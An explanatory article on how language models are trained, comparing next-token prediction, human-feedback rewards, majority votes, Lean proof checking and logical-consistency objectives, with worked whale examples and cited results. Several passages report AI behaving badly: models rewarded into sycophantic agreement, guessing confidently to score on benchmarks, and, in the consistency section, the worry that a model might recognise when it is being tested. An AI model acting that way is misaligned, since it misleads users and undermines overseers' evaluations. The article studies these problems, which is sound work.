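# Machine-checked proofs and logical consistency as training targets for AI

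## How a model learns from text, from agreement and from a formal check

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses those probabilities to write. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise or lower a measured quantity called the training target. For most of a model's training, the target is statistical agreement with a body of text, with the choices of people who compare answers, or with the answer the model itself gives most often, so an output can agree with all three and still be false.

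Some researchers propose other training targets. One is a mathematical proof written as computer code, which a program can check step by step regardless of anyone's opinion. Another is logical consistency, which means that a model's answers don't contradict each other. The opposing view is that text and informal grading of arguments are enough.

### Predicting the next word

Training starts with next-token prediction. Developers collect a very large body of text, the corpus, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm then nudges the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. The number that training lowers is the loss. In the notation of *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) it is

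$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. Probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Being confident and wrong about the next token is expensive, so the model does best when its probabilities have the same proportions as the text.

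Suppose a corpus completes the phrase "A whale is a" a hundred times, seventy times with "fish" and thirty times with "mammal", and nothing in the surrounding text separates the two groups. If the model gives "fish" probability $q$ and "mammal" the rest, its average loss on that word is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, that is, at $q = 0.7$. The loss there is 0.61. A model that knew its zoology and gave "mammal" 99% would have a loss of 3.23, more than five times as high. The best predictor of this corpus therefore writes "fish" 70% of the time, and if its users set it to always pick the likeliest word, it writes "fish" every time.

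False statements in real text tend to cluster, which helps a model predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in news articles where annotators had marked each event as having happened or not. Two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. While still only predicting text, a model can lower its loss by inferring from the start of a page what kind of page it is. After a paragraph of anatomy, for example, it can give "mammal" a higher probability.

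Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to the whale case on real models. He trained four small models of different sizes from scratch on corpora in which every mathematics problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. He then measured how much probability they gave the correct solution relative to all the wrong ones his error generator could have produced. A model that copied frequencies would score 50%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct one got between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four models, and he attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%, while the smaller three showed no preference for it. So training can filter out some random errors,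 but mostly not systematic ones. There was an exception in which the models did prefer the correct solution to one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. These are tiny models trained on artificial corpora, so the result is better evidence for the arithmetic of the whale case than for how a leading model in 2026 would behave.

The obvious remedy is cleaner text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that even a corpus without a single error would leave models producing confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Their proof turns a text generator into a sorter. Take any model, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain threshold probability. Then

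$$\text{rate of generated errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}$$

apart from correction terms that are usually small. Where nothing in the corpus would let anyone sort valid statements from invalid ones, the generator has to err. Birthdays are like this. No pattern links a person to a date, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries turn up again and again, and models rarely miss them.

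The bound applies only if the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match real frequencies. Next-token prediction tends to produce calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that the bound would not apply to a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program would predict text very poorly.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Here the second half of their argument comes in, which is about tests. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right beats silence. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues looked at, nine gave no credit at all for abstaining. Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

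| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins.

The *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) by Kalai and colleagues, includes an experiment in which a model is asked each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four leading models tested, but it also reduced their accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the same method raised every model's score. This is decent evidence for the incentive argument, at least as it applies to which methods developers would adopt, but it does not show how much of today's hallucination is due to the scoring.

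### Learning from a reward

After training a model on next-token prediction, developers usually turn to reinforcement learning. The model writes one or more answers to a prompt, a procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make answers with higher rewards more likely. The model no longer has a text to copy, so what it learns depends on how the rewards are assigned. They can come from a person, a vote or a program, and the same algorithm works with all three.

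In reinforcement learning from human feedback it comes, indirectly, from raters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the usual recipe: train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, fit a second model (the reward model) to those preferences, and then train the first model to score well with the second. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the mathematics. In the most common version, the fitting procedure chooses a reward $\hat r$ so that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ comes out as

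$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Raters are split evenly between two answers with equal rewards, and 73% of them prefer $y$ when its reward is one unit higher. The formula does not account for whether an answer is true, so if raters like answers that agree with the user, the model is rewarded for agreeing.

Training then magnifies the bias. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability for an answer is its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the total is 1, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. Say a user asserts that whales are fish, the untrained model agrees half the time, and agreement earns one unit more reward than correction. The trained model agrees 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$. Shapira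 and colleagues found such reward gaps to be common on real data. They also draw a contrast that underlies much of the case for formal checking. A bias towards wrong answers comes from a badly specified check if the reward is set by a proof checker or software tests, but from the raters' own preferences if the reward is set by raters.

A model can also be trained on its agreement with itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and gave reward 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the others. This majority-vote reward needs neither raters nor an answer key. It raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Self-agreement evidently helps when right answers coincide while wrong ones vary. The whale model has the opposite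 problem, because its wrong answers coincide. It says "fish" 70% of the time, so "fish" wins almost every vote among 64 answers, and training pushes the 70% towards 100%.

An outside check is a test that does not depend on the model's own assessment, such as an experiment or a proof checker. A checker's result can be used directly as a reward. Tan (2026) shows this for verified software in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

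### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as code. The program then checks that the proofs establish the statements. Of the several that exist, mathematicians most often use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

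Lean is based on type theory, in which every object has a type, as every value does in many programming languages. The notation `m : ℝ` means that `m` is a real number. Lean can check proofs because it treats propositions as types too. The members of a proposition's type are its proofs, so proving the proposition means constructing a member. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that each piece of code has the right type, which computers do well.

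Here is a complete theorem in Lean.

```lean
theorem whale_is_fish
    (Animal : Type)
    (InSea Fish : Animal → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ x, InSea x → Fish x)
    (whale : Animal)
    (h : InSea whale) :
    Fish whale := by
  apply rule
  exact h
```

The first line names the theorem. The second introduces a type, `Animal`, and the third introduces two properties that an animal may have. `InSea x` is the proposition that `x` lives in the sea. The fourth line assumes that, for every `x`, if `x` lives in the sea then `x` is a fish. As a function, `rule` takes an animal and a proof that it lives in the sea, and returns a proof that it is a fish. The next two lines name one particular animal and assume a proof, `h`, that it lives in the sea. The conclusion, `Fish whale`, comes after the colon. Everything up to `:=` is the formal statement, and the proof starts at `by`.

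At that point Lean displays one goal, `Fish whale`. The line `apply rule` matches the rule's conclusion to the goal, replaces `x` with `whale`, and leaves the rule's condition, `InSea whale`, as the new goal. The line `exact h` proves that goal using `h`, so no goals remain.

`apply` and `exact` are tactics, commands that help to build a proof. Here they build the short expression `rule whale h`, which is the function applied to its two inputs. Lean passes this expression to its kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects finished proofs. The kernel computes the expression's type, `Fish whale`, and accepts the proof because that type matches the statement. If the last line were `exact whale`, Lean would report an error because `whale` is an animal, not a proof.

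Other tactics do far more. In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) prove that a particle's kinetic energy is never negative with a single command, `positivity`, which works this out from the positive mass and the squared velocity. The kernel checks the resulting proof in the same way whether a person, a tactic or an AI system found it.

Most proofs build on earlier results, so Lean users share a library, Mathlib, whose theorems anyone can cite in a new proof. Krippendorf and colleagues report that on 24 September 2026 it had 289,120 theorems and 137,019 definitions from 772 contributors. Hales puts it at 2.5 million lines of code.

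### Valid, consistent and true

The theorem above is a valid proof that a whale is a fish, and Lean correctly accepted it because the conclusion follows from the assumptions. One of those assumptions is false, since many animals that live in the sea are not fish. If the person who wrote the proof also believes that whales are mammals and that no mammal is a fish, those beliefs contradict the theorem's assumptions, but the proof is still valid.

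A person can believe that whales are fish, breathe through gills and lay eggs. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but all three are false and the person has no proof of any of them. Krestnikov produced a large amount of text of this kind by swapping names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

A third person believes that whales are mammals because they are large, that whales are fish, and that no fish is a mammal. Whales are mammals, but their size is a bad argument for it, and the three beliefs contradict one another.

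The three properties constrain each other. Beliefs that contradict one another cannot all be true, so a contradiction proves that at least one of them is false, but not which one. A valid proof guarantees that its conclusion is true if its assumptions are true, but it does not establish the assumptions. This limitation matters little in pure mathematics, where the assumptions are definitions and a short list of axioms that mathematicians accept. In the whale example, most of the work is in checking the assumptions, because `rule` is a claim about animals, and finding out whether it holds means examining them.

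## The case for training on machine-checked proofs

Advocates of formal training start with pure mathematics, where few people dispute the assumptions, and want to reward a model when Lean accepts its proof. They say this reward is exact and needs no human labels, and that a model can safely train again on the proofs it has found. In their view, the model is then no longer limited to the level of the people whose text it first learned from.

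Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher, made this case in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), when language models could do very little mathematics. He predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade, and thought that building a superhuman mathematician first was the best chance of getting there. He saw mathematics as a means to general reasoning because anyone who can describe something precisely, such as a program, a chip or a physical model, can reason about it mathematically. A system able to learn any branch of mathematics should therefore be able to learn any formalised science.

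The obstacle was a shortage of material, because people had written only a tiny part of mathematics in code. The work was slow: the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Szegedy wanted a system that would do the translating itself (autoformalisation). He expected translating and proving to improve each other, because a better prover can fill larger gaps in a textbook argument and a better translator gives the prover more theorems to practise on. He also considered leaving out human mathematics and letting the system explore by itself, but that would need a measure of which theorems are interesting, which nobody has. It might also produce "alien mathematics" that people can't read. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he was still arguing for formal mathematics,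 now as the source of verifiable data that could help models surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

Vlad Tenev, who also runs the share-trading company Robinhood, and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic to build what they call mathematical superintelligence. In an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*, recorded in 2024, Tenev says that developers have nearly used up the text on the internet and that its quality sets "a ceiling to how smart these models can get". He wants to repeat the step from AlphaGo, a Go program that learned partly from human games, to AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself. Achim thinks mathematics is even better suited to this than Go, because a program that plays itself eventually reaches the best possible strategy, whereas in mathematics "there is no upper bound". He concedes that Lean shows whether a proof is correct but not whether the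 model is getting closer to one.

Carina Hong, who heads the company Axiom Math, calls her version "verified generation". In Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, she stresses that verified results compound, because once Lean has accepted one, later proofs and rounds of training can build on it without anyone checking it again. She compares this to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who relied on intuition until G. H. Hardy persuaded him to write proofs, which reportedly sharpened his thinking and let others use his results. Hong does not expect general AI without verified generation, saying, "We do not believe there is any other possible future."

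Hong and Harmonic's founders are selling such systems, and that claim goes further than the evidence. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper by academic supporters, is more restrained. It describes the field as at "an inflection point" and supports automatic feedback partly because it makes up for scarce data. The weakest part of the case is the expectation that skill at proofs will carry over to other subjects. Achim points out that training on code improves models' scores on reasoning tests, and Tenev cites his own career, in which a mathematics degree made business easier. Tenev extends this to history essays, but Achim doesn't make that claim.

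### From a textbook line to a reward

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind prepared for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, put the argument into practice. In this system, a language model translates a textbook statement, such as "the sum of two odd numbers is even," into Lean.

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. Another model, the prover, writes several candidates to replace it. One might be `exact hm.add_even hn`, which uses a library theorem about an odd number plus an even one. Lean rejects it because `hn` is a proof that `n` is odd. Another might be `exact hm.add_odd hn`, which uses the right theorem, so Lean accepts it. The rejected candidate gets reward 0 and the accepted one gets reward 1, and the training algorithm makes the accepted one more likely. After enough rounds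 on other problems, the prover can prove statements it couldn't prove at first, and can learn from those proofs too.

Google DeepMind (2024) translated around a million problems from ordinary language in this way and trained AlphaProof for weeks on millions of problems. The system looked for either a proof or a disproof of each statement, so it can learn even from bad translations. Suppose the translator had written `Odd (m + n)` by mistake. The prover could refute the statement with m = n = 1, and the refutation would be sound reasoning to learn from, though it wouldn't solve the original problem.

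*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. At the Olympiad, AlphaProof handled the non-geometry problems and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, the equivalent of a silver medal. That was a landmark at the time, though later systems have done much better. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts first translated the contest problems into the systems' formal languages.

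The claim about human labels is true of the proofs, which nobody had to grade, but people still wrote the million problems, the contest translations and the library of theorems such as `add_odd`. Tenev himself says that gaps in Mathlib slow progress, and in 2024 Mathlib had very little geometry.

### What eight attempts teach

The training algorithm has to turn a list of passes and failures into changes in the model. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, start from a common update rule called GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The rule then computes an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

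$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each accepted proof has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each rejected one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Training raises the probability of every token in the two accepted proofs and lowers the probability of every token in the other six.

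GRPO has two safeguards against a few lucky attempts changing the model drastically. The first compares the probability of an attempt under the changing model with its probability when the model wrote it. If the limit is 20%, for example, training on that batch stops raising the probability of an accepted proof once it has become 1.2 times as likely. The second is a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed earlier copy of the model.

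A success counts for more when it is rare. If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, the advantage of a passing attempt is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 2.65 when one attempt in eight passes and 0.38 when seven do. The model therefore learns most per success from problems it can only just solve. If no attempt passes, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing, even if one of the eight proofs went wrong only in its last line and the other seven were hopeless. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes.

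This arithmetic also settles a confusion about what formal training competes with. Latent Space contrasts a Lean check with "best guesses based on statistics", and lists GRPO among the guesses, next to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But GRPO is a rule for using rewards, and it works with whatever numbers stand in for $r_i$. Kim and Yun put Lean's verdicts there. Zuo and colleagues' majority vote would fit just as well. Say a model answers the whale question eight times, six times with "fish" and twice with "mammal":

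| Answer | Advantage if the reward is a majority vote | Advantage if an outside check sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish" (6 attempts) | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| "Mammal" (2 attempts) | −1.73 | +1.73 |

The same update rule, applied to the same answers, can push the model in opposite directions when the rewards differ. GRPO is statistical in that it compares each attempt with a sample of others, whether or not Lean supplies the reward. The term "statistical" better suits reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is itself an estimate of what raters would prefer. Latent Space also predicts that formal rewards will need fewer samples and improve models more. Testing this would require keeping the update rule fixed and changing only the source of the reward.

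### When every attempt fails

A numerical example makes Achim's concession about Lean look more serious. If a model can prove a theorem once in 900 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 0.9% of the time, and the other 99.1% of groups are wasted. The wasted share grows with the difficulty of the theorem, and the most valuable theorems are hard.

During the Olympiad, Google DeepMind had AlphaProof generate easier variations of each contest problem and kept training it on proofs of those variations until it found a full solution to the original.

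DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took another route. *Let's Reason Formally* (2025) cites it by its full title, which ends in "reinforcement learning for subgoal decomposition". Decomposing a theorem means splitting it into smaller statements and proving those. For example, to prove that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$, it is enough to prove that it is divisible by 2 and by 3. If the model proves each half once in 30 attempts, and the two are independent, it proves both together once in 900. If it works on the halves separately, about 24% of groups of eight attempts at each half include at least one success. Tenev had described much the same plan for Harmonic, with the number of lines of Lean as a measure of a problem's difficulty.

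Kim and Yun get more information from failed proofs. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the errors are. In the faulty whale proof that ended in `exact whale`, the first tactic, `apply rule`, was valid. Kim and Yun give −0.05 to each tactic before the first error, and −0.1 to the tactic that failed and everything after it, since those steps build on a broken one. Every tactic in an accepted proof gets 1. They subtract the group's pass rate from these scores and add the result to the advantage of each tactic's first token, usually the word that names the tactic. That token commits the proof to a strategy, and spreading the credit over the whole tactic worked less well in most of their comparisons.

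With this scheme, the model learns something even from a group of eight failures. The pass rate is 0, so training pushes against sound steps by 0.05 and against faulty ones by 0.1. The distinction between sound and faulty steps matters much less in the group with two passes, where a sound step in a rejected proof gets −0.88 and a faulty one −0.93, compared with +2.48 for a step in an accepted proof.

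Kim and Yun tried this on two provers with seven billion parameters each, using 10,000 training samples. MiniF2F is a set of competition problems and ProofNet is a set of undergraduate ones. The scores are the percentages proved within 64 attempts:

| Prover and test | Before | Reward for whole proofs | With step rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
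| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP data, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP data, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The gains are small, at most 2.5 points. The reward for whole proofs is the pure form of what Szegedy, Harmonic and Axiom advocate, and it had almost no effect in three of four cases. These results show that a model can improve very little even when its reward is exact. They don't show that formal rewards are weak in general, because the training runs were short and both provers had already learned from a large stock of checked proofs.

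The reward is also somewhat inexact. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds for each attempt and counted a proof that took longer as a failure, even if it was correct. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes produced better models than a limit of 30 seconds, perhaps because they favoured short proofs. A limit of 5 seconds produced the worst models. Jiang and colleagues point out that passing the check doesn't show that the formal statement matches the original problem or adds anything to mathematics.

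### Accepted proofs as training text

A model can learn from a proof checker without any reward. Developers can collect the proofs that the checker accepts and use them for next-token prediction. The claim that a model can safely train on its own output is strongest here, because a corpus of accepted proofs contains no invalid ones to imitate. In Krestnikov's experiments, by contrast, models trained on corpora full of wrong solutions often could not tell them from right ones.

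In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) tested such training on a problem small enough for them to measure everything. They trained a network with 6.7 million parameters to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to prove each answer to a simple checking program. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. Division confirms that 6 divides both numbers, and the equation $6 = 18 - 12$ shows that no larger number does, because anything that divides both 18 and 12 must also divide their difference. The greatest common divisor of any two whole numbers can be written this way, as a sum of multiples of the two (here $1 \times 18$ and $-1 \times 12$), so a program can check a proof with a few multiplications, without finding the answer itself.

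| What the network trained on | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 99.8% | none |
| Answers with accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with accepted proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The network in the second row gave the right answer without a valid proof about 38% of the time, so answering correctly and proving the answer were separate skills. Learning to produce valid proofs required training on the working as well as the finished proof, and accuracy fell by about a point in the process.

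Machine-checked proofs give users a guarantee about each individual answer. A model that is right 99.8% of the time on average may still be wrong about the question a user cares about. Amit and colleagues require a checker whose chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most a small number $s$, for every question and however the model behaves. If such a checker accepts a share $\beta$ of a model's answers, then the share of all the model's answers that are correct is at least $\beta - s$.

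The models in both rows with proofs learned by imitating accepted proofs. Amit and colleagues propose a separate reinforcement learning method for problems where no accepted proofs are available to imitate. Greatest common divisors are an easy case because Euclid's algorithm produces the answer and, with a little bookkeeping, the proof, whereas in research mathematics somebody has to find the first proof.

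Reusing checked output is riskier for the translator than for the prover. Szegedy warned in 2019 that if the system filters its translations too loosely, it will train the translator on wrong ones and produce worse ones each round. Lean can't prevent this because it has no access to the textbook. Szegedy also worried that the first translator would be too weak to start the loop, that the system would stall on mistranslated statements nobody could prove, or that it would master one field but never move on to the next. He proposed that the model predict only the approximate location of the formal statement in a mathematical space of statements, instead of committing to one translation. It would then work outwards from theorems already proved until it reached one close to that location.

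Language models made direct translation more practical than Szegedy expected. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, which he wrote with Wu, Jiang and others, reported perfect translations of 25.3% of a set of competition problems. Two years later, AlphaProof's developers translated their problems directly.

### From competition problems to new theorems

*Leanstral 1.5*, which Mistral AI released in July 2026, is a far stronger prover than the ones Kim and Yun trained. It has 119 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion at a time. After two stages of ordinary training on selected data, Mistral AI applied reinforcement learning with CISPO, an update rule related to GRPO, in two settings. In one, the model receives a statement to prove or disprove, submits an attempt, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. In the other, it completes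 partial proofs by editing files, running commands and looking up the current goal. A separate program then checks that it has proved the requested theorems.

Leanstral proves every problem in MiniF2F and 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam, a hard American undergraduate math competition. Seed-Prover 1.5 solves seven fewer PutnamBench problems and costs an estimated \$300 or more per problem, compared with about \$4 for Leanstral. Some provers score higher on PutnamBench, but they cost more to run or receive hints in ordinary language.

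It is hard to say how much of this comes from training on Lean's verdicts. Mistral AI also tested the finished model with different token limits. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 problems at 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 at 200,000, 493 at a million and 587 at four million. The parameters were the same throughout, so the thirteenfold rise came from letting the model work longer with access to Lean. Training may well have taught the model to use the extra tokens, since one of the two training settings consisted of this kind of work. But the score of 587 is evidence for the combination of training and longer work with Lean.

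The same difficulty applies to Axiom Math's AxiomProver, which the company describes in *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* as an autonomous ensemble of agents. It solved eight of the twelve problems in the December 2025 Putnam within the exam time and the other four over the following days. Latent Space reports that the best undergraduates scored 110 out of 120, but they did not have the extra days. One of AxiomProver's shorter solutions was 652 lines long and took 110 minutes and seven million tokens. Liu (2026) reports in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that general-purpose models given Lean as a tool have also solved all twelve.

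Competition problems can't settle whether there is a ceiling at human level, because people wrote them and know the answers. Research problems are a better test. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026 five journals had accepted papers by human authors with proofs from Axiom's system. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* continues the list to December 2026. In most of these projects, mathematicians did much of the work and AxiomProver wrote the formal version, sometimes taking results from the literature as assumptions.

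A project from October went further. Axiom asked AxiomProver to formalise and improve a theorem by Lech Mazur about the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mazur had proved that some positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. AxiomProver developed a sharper version by itself and formalised the main result. The new version gives an explicit lower bound on the proportion, which is tiny but did not appear in any human text.

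That supports Achim's view that the supply of theorems never runs out, and it goes slightly beyond what people had written. Hong goes too far when she adds that "Anything that can be specified can be proven". Gödel showed that any consistent list of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or refute from it. A prover given such a statement would fail on every attempt and get no indication of why. The more practical limit is still that all eight attempts in a group can fail.

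Formalising proofs can also correct errors in published mathematics. While formalising a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, part of the classification of the basic building blocks of finite groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to one of the proof's assertions. Other proofs of the theorem are still valid, and Axiom's mathematicians wrote a new one. A model trained to predict the published proof's text would have learned the false assertion too.

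## The case for training on logical consistency

Formal proof can't settle most questions people ask a language model. Lean can't check a forecast, a piece of medical advice or a verdict on whether a reply was rude. But a model's answers to related questions can contradict each other. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right one, so some researchers want to train models to avoid contradictions.

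The broadest case for this comes from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They start from the fact that present training targets score each answer alone. In next-token prediction, the loss adds up separate terms for separate pieces of text. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on one prompt and one answer, whether a rater or a proof checker sets it. (A majority-vote reward does compare answers, but only answers to the same question.)

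Many properties that people want from a model concern how its answers relate to each other. For example, a sycophantic model praises an essay when the user sounds proud of it and criticises the same essay when the user sounds doubtful. Either reply could be fair on its own, so the fault shows only when the two are compared, which ordinary training never does.

Pres and colleagues accept that ordinary training can produce consistency if the text is broad enough, but they think public text is running out while the contradictions remain. Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that some contradictions would persist however much text a model was trained on. Suppose half the writers in a corpus say that whales are fish and half say that they are not, and the first group produces 70% of the casual text and 30% of the formal text. The best possible next-token predictor then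 gives "whales are fish" a probability of 0.7 after a casual question and 0.3 after a formal one. More data would only bring a trained model closer to those two probabilities.

Using style in this way is sound for predicting text, because style is evidence about the author. But style is not evidence about whales, so a user who asks casually should get the same answer as one who asks formally. Dragonevskiy concludes that only a training term that compares answers across phrasings can remove the difference. Rewarding true answers to both phrasings would also remove it in principle, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

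### Scoring answers together

Pres and colleagues propose a consistency function, $\phi$, which takes several questions $x_{1:n}$ with the model's answers $y_{1:n}$ and returns 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. In its basic form it is

$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1$$

Here $R$ is a relation between the questions, and $S$ is the relation that must then hold between the answers. The term $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the implication holds and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, $R$ holds when two prompts contain the same question but reveal different user opinions, and $S$ holds when the two answers mean the same. For factual claims, $R$ can hold when two statements contradict each other, and $S$ then holds when they receive opposite verdicts. For example, a model that has just learned that whales are mammals would have to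 stop labeling "whales breathe through gills" as true.

The combined training target is

$$\max_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:n})}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big]\Big]$$

The first term is an ordinary training score for single answers, written so that higher is better. The second is the average of $\phi$ over the model's answers, so a model that contradicts itself on 30% of related questions loses $0.3\lambda$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts relative to everything else. The first term is necessary because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything never contradicts itself.

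Developers can maximise this sum with reinforcement learning, using $\phi$ to reward a whole set of answers. Pres and colleagues call that a soft constraint, because a model can still trade some consistency for a better ordinary score. A hard constraint would admit only models that satisfy $\phi$ completely. Gradient-based training can't easily enforce a hard constraint, so in practice a program discards contradictory answers while the model is in use.

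Another method, posterior regularisation, finds the consistent pattern of answers closest to the model's current behaviour and moves the model towards it. The usual shortcut is to sample sets of answers to related questions, discard any set that contains a contradiction, and train on the rest. This resembles training on proofs that Lean has accepted, except that the answers in a consistent set can all be false.

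One objection is that somebody still has to write $\phi$ and find the related questions. Pres and colleagues reply that language models can spot contradictions, which is much easier than producing good answers. That seems right for plain factual contradictions, but it is less clear for vaguer relations, such as whether two refusals follow the same principle. A language model checking consistency also lacks the exactness of Lean's kernel.

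They also consider the worry that a model trained to behave consistently everywhere, and to describe its behaviour correctly, may form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They answer that a model that describes itself accurately is easier to oversee, and that they want only to repair particular faults, not to make models perfectly consistent. Even their leading example needs care, because *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training often amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic.

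### Probabilities as prices

When a model assigns probabilities to statements, we can measure how much they contradict each other. Suppose it assigns 0.7 to "whales are fish" and 0.5 to "whales are not fish". Treat each probability as the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Someone who buys both tickets spends $1.20 and gets back $1, because exactly one of the statements is true. The buyer loses $0.20 whether or not whales are fish, and that loss measures the contradiction.

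A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is safe from every Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that all the probabilities could come from a single probability distribution. Coherence applies to more than a statement and its negation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also tests nested events. For example, a whale can't be more likely to be over twenty metres long than to be over ten.

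Lowering either price can remove the guaranteed loss. Lowering the second to 0.3 leaves the model fairly sure that whales are fish, while lowering the first to 0.5 leaves it undecided. *Self-CTRL* (2026) makes a similar choice explicit for models whose explanations don't match their behaviour. Its training target includes a weight that determines how far to change each.

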